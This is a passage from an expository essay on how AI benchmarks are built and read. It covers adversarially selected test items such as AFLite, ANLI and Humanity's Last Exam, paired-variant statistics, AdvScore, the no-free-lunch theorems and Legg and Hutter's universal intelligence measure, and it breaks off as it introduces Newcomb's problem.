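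The 2024 version of Kosinski's study was much stricter. To pass one of its 40 tasks, a model had to answer correctly about eight related stories, including some in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 passed 20%. A model that always answered with the label would have passed none. In a 2025 reassessment of the field, Ullman and two colleagues argued that some tests measure more than reasoning about beliefs, and that researchers disagreed partly because they hadn't settled whether a model should match people's answers or the process behind them. By then, o1 could answer most questions on the cleaned version of ToMi, another test built on such stories.

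### Explaining a concept and misapplying it

A test can also ask a model to explain a concept and then use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when completing a poem in that scheme, it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. Mancoridis and colleagues call such cases potemkins, after the legendary fake villages.

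Their argument begins with exams for people. A few questions can establish that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and Fₕ the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

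Anyone who answers the keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. This inference fails for a model whose misunderstandings lie outside Fₕ, because such a model can answer the keystone correctly and still get other questions wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, all from early 2025 or before, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When GPT-4o had defined a concept correctly, it failed to produce a valid example 38% of the time and failed at editing examples 35% of the time. The paper reports its failure rate for classifying examples as 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 1, which means it got about 27% of the yes-or-no questions wrong.

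These results are a good reason not to assume that a model can use a concept just because it can define it. The failures themselves are harder to interpret, because the argument takes people's errors as the standard. It assumes that people who can define these concepts rarely misapply them, which is far from obvious. Many students can define Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and still fail to spot it in a table of payoffs. In such cases, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either, so it is not a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a keystone may need several questions. Even if no person would make a particular combination of errors, a model may make it because of an auxiliary demand rather than a failure to understand the concept. Rhyme, for instance, depends on sound, and a language model that works with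 written tokens has to learn pronunciation indirectly.

### How to build a fair variant

These disputes suggest a procedure for making altered problems:

1. Change one factor at a time. If new numbers are also larger, a drop could come from either change.
2. Give both versions to people. If they also do worse on the variant, it is probably harder or ambiguous.
3. Test separately any step that the alteration adds, since people may find it easy when a model doesn't.
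4. Make several variants of each problem and report all of them, because keeping only those a model fails guarantees a drop.
5. Compare results problem by problem, as well as by average score.

McNemar's test makes the last comparison for one variant per problem. Suppose a model takes 100 problems and a variant of each. It solves both versions of 70 problems and neither version of 16, and these 86 pairs don't reveal whether the alteration made a difference. Of the other 14, it solves 12 only in the original form and 2 only in the altered form. If the alteration had no effect, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Writing b for the 12 and c for the 2,

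statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (12 − 2)² / 14 ≈ 7.1

A value this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time by the usual approximation, and 1.3% of the time by an exact calculation for 14 coin tosses, so chance is an unlikely explanation either way.

The model solved 82% of the originals and 72% of the variants. Długosz and colleagues grouped each problem with its variants because versions of the same problem are not independent. If an evaluator instead treated the originals and variants as two unrelated sets of 100 problems, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and the data would look inconclusive.

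### What caused the drop?

McNemar's test can show that a drop is real, but the same 12 and 2 could have several causes. Further experiments can separate them:

| Possible cause | Next experiment | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model had memorised the originals | Write new problems of the original kind | It scores no better on these than on the variants |
| The variants need harder arithmetic | Allow a calculator for both versions | The gap closes |
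| The variants add a step, such as finding positions | Supply the result of that step | The gap closes |
| The variants are ambiguous | Ask people to solve them | People's answers differ too |
| The model's method works only for the familiar form | Control for all of the above | The gap remains |

Several causes can operate at once, so help that closes only half of the gap would also be informative. The help must not supply the ability being tested, as a list of letter positions might if it made the rule obvious.

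If memory caused the drop, that is a reason to doubt the 82% score, which includes recalled answers, but not the 72% score, which comes from problems the model had not seen.

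## Items chosen because a model failed them

An evaluator who writes many variants of a problem and keeps only those that a model fails guarantees a low score. In adversarial selection, people deliberately choose or write items that some model gets wrong. The model whose errors determine which items enter the test is called the adversary model.

Test makers use two methods to select items that a particular model, called the adversary, fails. Some filter an existing set, removing the items that are easy for the adversary. Others write new items with a model in the loop, trying each draft on the adversary and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Test makers adopted both methods because models matched people on standard language tests but still failed simple questions about the same skills.

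### How AFLite filters a test

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced a filter called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Their items are short stories with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. In one, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the solver has to say which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote about 53,000 usable items, and the filter then worked as follows:

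1. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 6,000 of the items, which they then discarded.
2. They used this model to turn each of the other 47,000 items into a list of numbers, the model's internal representation of the text.
3. They drew 10,000 items at random and trained a linear classifier, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, to predict the right answer. It then predicted the answers to all the items outside its training sample. They did this 64 times with different samples.
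4. They gave each item a score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. They removed the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 75%.
6. They went back to step 3 with the remaining items, and stopped when fewer than 500 items qualified for removal or fewer than 10,000 were left.

In the first pass, an item falls outside the training sample about 50 out of 64 times. If the classifiers get it right 45 of those times, its score is 90% and it is a candidate for removal. One removed item was about a monkey who played with balls and ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A classifier can solve this by matching a pleasant word to the thing the monkey liked, without understanding the sentence. The filter left 12,282 items. People got 94% of them right, and the best models got between 59% and 79%, depending on how much training data they had.

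In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues argued for using the filter more widely. They applied it to SNLI, a test of natural language inference in which the solver reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. A model that saw only the second sentence still got 72% right, where guessing would get about 33%, so many of the items contained clues that had nothing to do with inference. Filtering cut that model's accuracy to 48.5%, and cut RoBERTa's accuracy with both sentences from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random subset of the same size lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only about four points, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop.

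People's accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite removes predictable items, whether the cause is a clue in the item or a skill the model has learned. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard items that are just easy.

### Writing items to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of the same kind, called ANLI. A paid writer saw a short passage and a target answer, such as "definitely correct", and wrote a statement to fit. The model judged the statement immediately. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it was wrong, other people checked the target answer, and the test sets contain only statements for which they confirmed the model's error.

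| Round | Adversary model | Drafts it got wrong, before checking | Drafts it got wrong, confirmed | Its score on the finished test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 19.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 17.5% | 8.6% | 20.4% |

The model's score of zero in the first round was certain in advance, because the items were chosen for its failure on them. In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues switched at random between several trained copies of RoBERTa, and one copy sometimes correctly answered an item that another had failed. RoBERTa's scores were still well below the 33% expected from guessing.

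The results for rounds 2 and 3, in the middle columns, are very different. People who earned a bonus for fooling the model had a confirmed success with about one draft in twelve. About half of the model's apparent errors were not confirmed when checked, which suggests that many of the drafts that fooled it were also unclear or wrong.

### Two equal models and an unequal test

Choosing items because one model failed them can make two equally good models score differently. Suppose models A and B each take 1,000 items, and their errors are unrelated. Each model always fails 100 of the items and passes each of the other 900 with probability 90%, so each has an expected score of 81%.

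Someone runs A once and keeps the items it fails. On average there are 190: the 100 that A always fails and 90 that it failed by chance. A's score on this test is 0%. If A takes the test again, it passes about 81 of the 90 it failed by chance and scores 81/190, or about 43%. B's errors are independent of A's, so for B these are 190 ordinary items, and it scores about 81%.

Anyone who saw only the new test would conclude that B is far better than A. A worse model could also beat A there. A model that always fails 200 of the 1,000 items and passes the rest 90% of the time has an expected score of 72% on the full set, and the same on the new test if its errors are unrelated to A's.

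B's result depends on how much it resembles A. In every row below, B is exactly as good as A on the full set.

| Share of the 100 items A always fails that B always fails too | B's score on the selected test |
|---|---|
| 10% (what chance would give) | 81% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 43% |

Testing A several times before selecting items removes the luck but not the unfairness. Keeping only the items that A fails five times out of five removes almost all those it failed by chance and leaves about 100. A then scores 0% on every retest, while B still scores 81%.

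A's first score of zero has a likelihood ratio of 1, because choosing items that A had failed guaranteed that score whether or not A had the ability. The evidence about A's ability is its 190 failures in 1,000 attempts, and readers can't see that rate if someone publishes the 190 items without mentioning the other 810.

### Eighteen adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether such effects occur in practice. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test items, then filtered four datasets using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary. They then ran all 18 models on every filtered test.

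Filtering made the tests harder. Most models had scored 80 to 90% on MNLI, another inference dataset, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Scores fell less on two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, where most models stayed far above chance.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, the model used to filter the test. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this may be noise, since all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the hardest versions of the test, where a few lucky answers can move a model several places. But when models took tests that they had filtered themselves, almost every model fell in rank, usually by several places, and none rose. Noise alone should have raised some of the weaker models. The model that took the test and the one that filtered it were trained separately from the same starting point,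 so sharing that starting point was enough to put a model at a disadvantage.

Filtering also raised the share of disputed items. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed about the items that remained. Some of these items may be difficult, others ambiguous or mislabeled. Faulty items can account for a large share of a strong model's failures, and adversarial selection keeps only the items the model failed.

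Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most of their models scored around chance, but RoBERTa, which had been the adversary, scored clearly below chance. They had only two adversary models to examine, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on filtering. All of their models are small and old by current standards, and the effect could be larger or smaller today.

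### The case against adversarial benchmarks

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making a useful benchmark.

When a test consists of items that one model (the adversary) failed, a new model can rank first by making either fewer errors than the adversary or different ones, because the items that would reveal its own errors never entered the test. This gives developers an incentive to build models that make different errors, which they could try to do by avoiding the adversary's training data.

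They also complain that choosing items this way narrows the test's coverage. If the adversary model handles negation perfectly, items that depend on the word "not" drop out, and a later model that ignores the word loses no marks. The test then no longer measures the whole ability, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation.

Bowman's talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, which draws on both papers, adds that the method would work just as well on people. Anyone who makes mistakes can score 0% on a test made entirely of those mistakes. A method that can give competent English speakers a zero in English doesn't measure how much any test-taker understands. Bowman also worries about underclaiming, which means describing AI systems as weaker than the evidence warrants. People who run the systems may stop listening to critics whose assessments are plainly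 wrong, even if those critics hope to discourage careless use.

It is sometimes possible to undo the effect of selecting hard items. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, divide items into levels of difficulty and write a model's overall accuracy as

accuracy = sum over levels h of p(h) × R(h)

where p(h) is the share of items at level h and R(h) is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a model passes 95% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of the original items are easy, it scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. If a new test reverses the proportions, the score falls to 59%, although the model is the same. Someone who knows both accuracies and the original proportions can work back from the new test to 86%.

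Reweighting the results of the new test can recover a model's accuracy on the original set only if the new test's hard items are typical of the hard items in that set. A test maker can ensure this by measuring difficulty with a range of other models and drawing hard items at random. Items chosen because the tested model failed them are not typical, since its accuracy on them will be far below 50%, and reweighting cannot correct for this.

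### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting questions that leading models couldn't answer. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 for questions without pictures. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

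The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts by experts to stump the models. About 13,000 succeeded, so about four in five failed. Human reviewers then cut the successful questions to the final set.

On the finished exam in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues state that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the nonzero scores to luck, as in model A's retest, and warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

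Selection against particular models can't fully explain the low scores, however. Grok 2 wasn't used in the screening and scored only 3.0%. If the questions had mainly exploited quirks of the screening models, an outside model should have done much better, as B did in the calculation. The questions were hard for the models of that time in general. A low score was therefore fair evidence that a model couldn't answer questions like these, but poor evidence about its academic knowledge as a whole, because the screening had removed the questions that the models could answer.

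These scores don't show how well current models perform. A later model's high score is more informative than the screening models' low scores were, because choosing questions that the screening models failed can't help it pass. Its remaining failures need careful interpretation, partly because some answers in the key are wrong, including those for 16 of the 99 physics questions that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed.

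Newer benchmarks use similar screens. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science tasks, discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models solved, and predicts that the resulting set will be biased against those models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business judgment, accepted a question only if Claude Haiku 4.5 covered an average of no more than 60% of the points on the question's checklist over five attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but the test may still put Claude Haiku 4.5 at a disadvantage.

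### The car wash

The public also selects questions adversarially. People try questions on chatbots and share the ones that get silly answers, as they did with the strawberry question. In early 2026 the popular question was whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away if you want to wash your car. Chatbots often recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes how AI sceptics took this as confirmation that the systems aren't intelligent.

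Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it never gave the right answer. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. When the prompt instead gave it details about the user, including where the car was parked, it was right only 30% of the time. The model could evidently work out that the car has to be at the car wash, but it didn't do so unless something made it consider the goal.

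*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the successful prompt alone, but only 0 to 30% of the time when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products. That counts against the model's reliability, though still only on one question.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested whether the weakness was general. They built 1,145 items in which a request full of numbers hides something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight scored below 30%.

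These rates depend on how the researchers chose the items. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as the adversary. If the adversary spotted the trap, another model rewrote the item to hide it better, and only items that caused a failure went into the benchmark. All four adversaries were among the 12 models tested. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Still, models that hadn't served as adversaries also failed often, so the items are unlikely to exploit only the quirks of those four.

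The grading was also strict, since a model passed only if it pointed out the problem and declined the request. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request on 44% of the items. An answer that mentions the problem and then does the sums may be unhelpful, but it doesn't show ignorance of what a slotted spoon is.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense and fail to apply it, because four models responded correctly more than 90% of the time when asked about the impossible part on its own. But this follow-up test included only cases in which the model had detected the trap the first time, so a high score was to be expected. The four models had shown no sign of detecting a problem on 29% to 60% of the items, and the test doesn't show whether they had the necessary common sense for those.

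### What adversarial tests are good for

Nie and colleagues had a good reason to look for failures. Ordinary tests contain many similar, easy items, and a high average can hide a fault that affects only a few of them. If a system fails one request in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 items has less than a 10% chance of including any such failure, while someone who suspects where the fault lies may find it in an afternoon.

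Adversarial tests are also the natural way to check a universal claim. If a developer states that a system never gives a wrong dose, one valid counterexample refutes the statement, even if the tester set out to find one and tried many items first.

Developers can also use the failures to improve a model. When Nie and colleagues added the first two rounds of ANLI to BERT's training, its score on the first round's test rose from 0% to 57%. That test used new passages, so the gain did not come just from memorizing the training items. BERT's scores on the ordinary inference tests hardly changed.

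The critics accept much of this. Bowman recommends adversarial collection for analyzing how models behave and for comparing the robustness of a known group of models. Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition in which people try to fool each of several systems, measuring how hard it is to find valid failures. This treats the systems alike because each faces items aimed at its own weaknesses. In the earlier calculation, A and B are equally good, and people would need about the same number of attempts per failure for each.

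### Checking the items on people

An item that fools a model may fool people as well. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvScore to measure how much harder an item is for models than for people. The paper applies it to four question sets, using answers from ten models and 9,347 human responses (the count given in its abstract).

They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to all the answers, which put people and models on the same scale of ability. The score for item j is

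AdvScoreⱼ = μⱼ / (1 + δⱼ) × (1 + κⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the group's average. The term δⱼ measures how much the estimated chances of success differ among the most skilled people, since a large difference may mean the item is unclear. The term κⱼ, which lies between 0 and 1, raises the score of items that separate strong test takers from weak ones. A set's score is the average of its items' scores.

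| Question set | Average μ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Two of the four sets designed to be hard for models turned out to be easier for models than for people, partly because of their age. Bamboogle consists of simple two-step questions, such as what the capital of the second-largest American state is, and models had improved at these by 2022. A failure on such a set would be weak evidence of how models compare with people, because people often fail it too.

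There is reason for some caution about AdvQA's first place, since Sung and colleagues created the set and used AdvScore to reward its writers. The penalty for unclear items is also mild. δⱼ can't exceed 0.5, so even the greatest possible disagreement reduces an item's score by only a third. If every expert finds a question equally confusing, δⱼ is close to zero and there is almost no penalty, although μⱼ is then unlikely to be large either.

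### When a selected failure counts

A failure that someone went looking for can still be good evidence, but how much support it needs depends on the claim.

A model's failure on an item refutes a claim that the model is perfectly reliable, as long as people agree on the right answer. When asked whether they would walk or drive to the car wash, most people say they would drive, but a sizeable minority say they would walk. A tester should therefore ask people the same question the model got, with the same answer choices, and see whether those who chose walking change their minds when someone mentions the car.

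A claim that the system has a general weakness also requires new items. The tester states a hypothesis, for example that the model overlooks an object that must come along when the question mentions a short distance. The tester then writes new items to test it, such as taking a bicycle to be repaired or a dog to the vet, and reports the results on all of them. The original question doesn't count, because the model's failure on it suggested the hypothesis. The set also needs matched items without the trap, such as walking 100 metres to post a letter, because otherwise a model could pass by always recommending the car. If the model fails 30 of 50 new trap items and hardly any of the matched ones, the weakness is real. If it fails only two of the trap items, its failure on the viral question was probably an isolated error.

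A claim about how often users get bad answers also requires knowing how often such questions come up in ordinary use. If one request in 2,000 to a general chatbot contains a hidden requirement of this kind, and the model misses it 60% of the time, the weakness leads to bad answers on three requests in 10,000. In an app for planning errands, where such questions might make up a tenth of all requests, the same weakness would lead to bad answers on 6% of them.

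## No-free-lunch theorems and fair problems

Someone who searches long enough can usually find an item that a given system fails. Any system that learns from examples is mathematically certain to fail some possible test. This is one consequence of the no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s showing that all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. The theorems prove that a system's average score depends on which problems are counted and how much weight each one gets. They don't prove that no system can be better in general than another, though people sometimes cite them as proof of this.

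### Three bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A predictor learns whether some kinds are tasty and then has to judge the rest. If it has learned about five kinds, three remain, and each may be tasty or not, which gives 2³ = 8 possible answer keys.

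The table compares two predictors. One has liked every bowl so far and answers yes, yes, yes. The other answers yes, no, no.

| Answer key | Right answers from "yes, yes, yes" | Right answers from "yes, no, no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 3 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
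| no, no, no | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other predictor also averages 1.5, because each of its guesses is right under exactly four of the eight keys. Every predictor is also wrong on all three bowls under one key, the one that is the opposite of all its guesses.

Feedback between questions doesn't help. In another version, the predictor gets one bowl each morning for three mornings and learns each result before it guesses again. It could follow any of 128 strategies. Each strategy gets all three guesses right in one of the eight possible histories, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one.

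### The general results

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result for learning from labelled examples. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes it as

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

for any two learning methods A and B. Here d is the training data, Φ is a method's error on inputs outside that data, and E is the expected value. The equation rests on three assumptions:

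- only inputs outside the training data count;
- every possible labelling of those inputs is equally probable;
- the measure of error is suitably even-handed, as when every wrong answer costs one point.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, in which a method looks for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. A problem f gives each option a value. If m is the number of options tried and Φ is now any measure of success based on the values found, then

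Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

where the sum covers every possible problem. The numbers of options and values must be finite, and trying the same option twice counts only once. With three options that are each worth 0 or 1, for example, there are again eight problems, and any method that tries two options finds a 1 in six of them. That includes a method that always heads for the options that look worst.

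The search theorem covers only methods that learn about a problem by trying options. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which uses the known structure of a problem to rule out whole groups of options without trying them. A solver who takes a test with written instructions has a similar advantage, since reading the rules of a puzzle tells it a good deal about moves it hasn't made.

### What the theorems imply about tests

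Every predictor, good or bad, would fail on some possible answer key. The existence of such a key therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a particular predictor is bad. Likewise, showing only that some conceivable task would defeat an AI system doesn't distinguish that system from its rivals.

Whether another system would pass the task makes little difference to whether a failure should count. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a weaker theorem from the original that doesn't require all problems to be equally probable. It says that for every learning method, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other method does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, a method is trained on at most half of the possible inputs. Some labelling then gives it an expected error of at least a quarter, while another method makes no errors. But that other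 method might give those same answers whatever the data. Another system's success therefore doesn't prove that it is more able, though it does prove that the task is possible, unlike the river crossings that nobody could solve.

The theorems also show how much a score depends on how the problems are weighted. Wolpert describes a search method's expected performance as an inner product, which means multiplying its result on each problem by that problem's probability and adding the products. The same calculation works for the oatmeal example. Suppose the key "yes, yes, yes" has a probability of 65% and the other seven keys have 5% each. The predictor that always says yes then averages 0.65 × 3 + 0.05 × 9 = 2.4 right answers, while the other averages 0.65 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.2. If "yes, no, no" has the 65% instead, the two averages switch. Benchmark makers choose such weights when they decide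 which tasks to include and how many of each.

### What does not follow

The no-free-lunch theorems don't imply that all tests are equally relevant. An average over every possible answer key for an arithmetic test would include keys that mark 7 + 5 = 12 wrong, and failing under those keys doesn't make anyone worse at arithmetic. In most tests of ability, the subject matter determines the right answers, and the test's makers choose only the questions.

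One system can still be generally better than another under the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert did not deny this about methods in practice, and wrote in 2020 that the theorems are no reason to treat all problems as equally probable. But Wolpert does insist that someone who prefers a method must say which patterns the real world has, not just that it has some, and why the method suits them. This is needed because as many ways of weighting problems favour method A as favour method B.

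Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that assuming equal weights means assuming that learning is impossible. If tasty and not tasty remain equally probable for the next bowl however many bowls the predictor has tried, it can't learn from experience. The assumption therefore isn't neutral, and Wolpert has to justify it as much as others have to justify theirs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of patterns to consider. Theorists can prove that such a method does nearly as well as the best pattern in the model, which is a reason to use it even though no method succeeds whatever the world is like.

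Anyone who trusts a test has already rejected the assumption that all problems have equal weight. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means training each one on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. Wolpert shows that, under that assumption, cross-validation does only as well as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that does worst. By the same reasoning, a system that had passed a thousand items would be no more likely to pass the next one than a system that had failed them all. So a developer can't appeal to the theorems to dismiss a system's failures and still take credit for its successes.

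Tests become informative again under the modest assumption that new items come from the same source as the old ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) considers someone who tries 100 million models on 20,000 items and keeps the best. Under this assumption, there is a better than 99% chance that the chosen model's error rate on new items will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test.

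Methods can differ in useful ways even when their averages are equal. Wolpert and Macready point out that one method may beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose by a little on many. Suppose A wins by 30 points on each of 10 problems and B wins by 1 point on each of 300. The totals are the same, but someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters should choose A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also describe results by Gordon Belot showing that, in some problems about predicting endless sequences, for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so some methods are better than others but none is best.

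### Why real problems are not like random ones

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people actually want to solve have simple patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the shortest program has to contain nearly the whole list.

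If all strings of a given length are equally probable, the chance that some program at least k bits shorter than the string can print it is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 20, that is about one in 500,000. Weighting all strings equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on data with no pattern to learn. Real data are very different. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several standard datasets, most of the labels shrank far below the size random labels would need.

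They also tested whether networks prefer simple patterns in kinds of data they weren't designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted the labels well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another experiment, they generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The more complicated the formula, the lower the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave the sequence. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller ones did. Even GPT-2 networks with random, untrained values were much more likely than a series of coin tosses to produce repetitive sequences.

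A method can therefore do well on a wide range of real problems if it favours simple patterns and those problems tend to have them. Wolpert objected that similar earlier work only assumes a different set of weights. Goldblum and colleagues also assume different weights, but they give evidence that theirs better match the problems people have.

A simple pattern isn't always easy to use, however. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does only a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from carrying out many short programs. For example, a few lines of code can solve the Tower of Hanoi, but the reasoning models of 2025 couldn't reliably write out the full solution.

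No-free-lunch theorems concern only problems that a method can't learn, not individual items chosen to fool a trained model. The question about driving to the car wash is an ordinary question with an ordinary answer, so no theorem is an excuse for a model that gets it wrong.

### A test made of every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a preference for simplicity into a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment could be a game, a puzzle or anything else that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, as long as a computer could in principle calculate the chances of each response. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

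Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20.

On this measure, failing in a simple environment lowers an agent's score far more than failing in a complicated one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure gives simple environments too much weight. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. Nobody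 can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the complexity K of every environment.

The measure also depends on the programming language used to define K, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They didn't consider this a serious problem, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so changing the language changes K by no more than a constant. But a constant can greatly change the weights, since adding 20 bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by about a million.

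Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can reverse the measure's ranking of agents. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings nothing forever. They then give this environment 99.9% of the weight and spread the other 0.1% over all environments. An agent that begins with the right action scores more than 0.999, and one that begins with the wrong action scores less than 0.001, no matter how well either does anywhere else. This still counts as a universal measure because every environment has a nonzero weight.

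Leike and Hutter showed that an agent with the highest possible score on one reference machine can score almost zero on another. They also showed that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes close to the highest possible score on some machine. They call the contrived machines in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to allow only machines that are easy to translate into some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

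Makers of ordinary benchmarks have the same freedom on a smaller scale. Evaluators can limit its effect by looking for results that hold under any choice of weights. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in a set and better on some, it scores higher overall under any weights that give every task some importance. However, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be ahead of another in this way over all computable environments. For any agent that a rival seems to beat everywhere, they can construct an environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival. To show that one system is better in this way, an evaluator first has to exclude environments that single out particular agents, and explain what is wrong with those environments.

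### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs, has such an account. It came out of a dispute over a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who may take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

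| | She predicted "only B" | She predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

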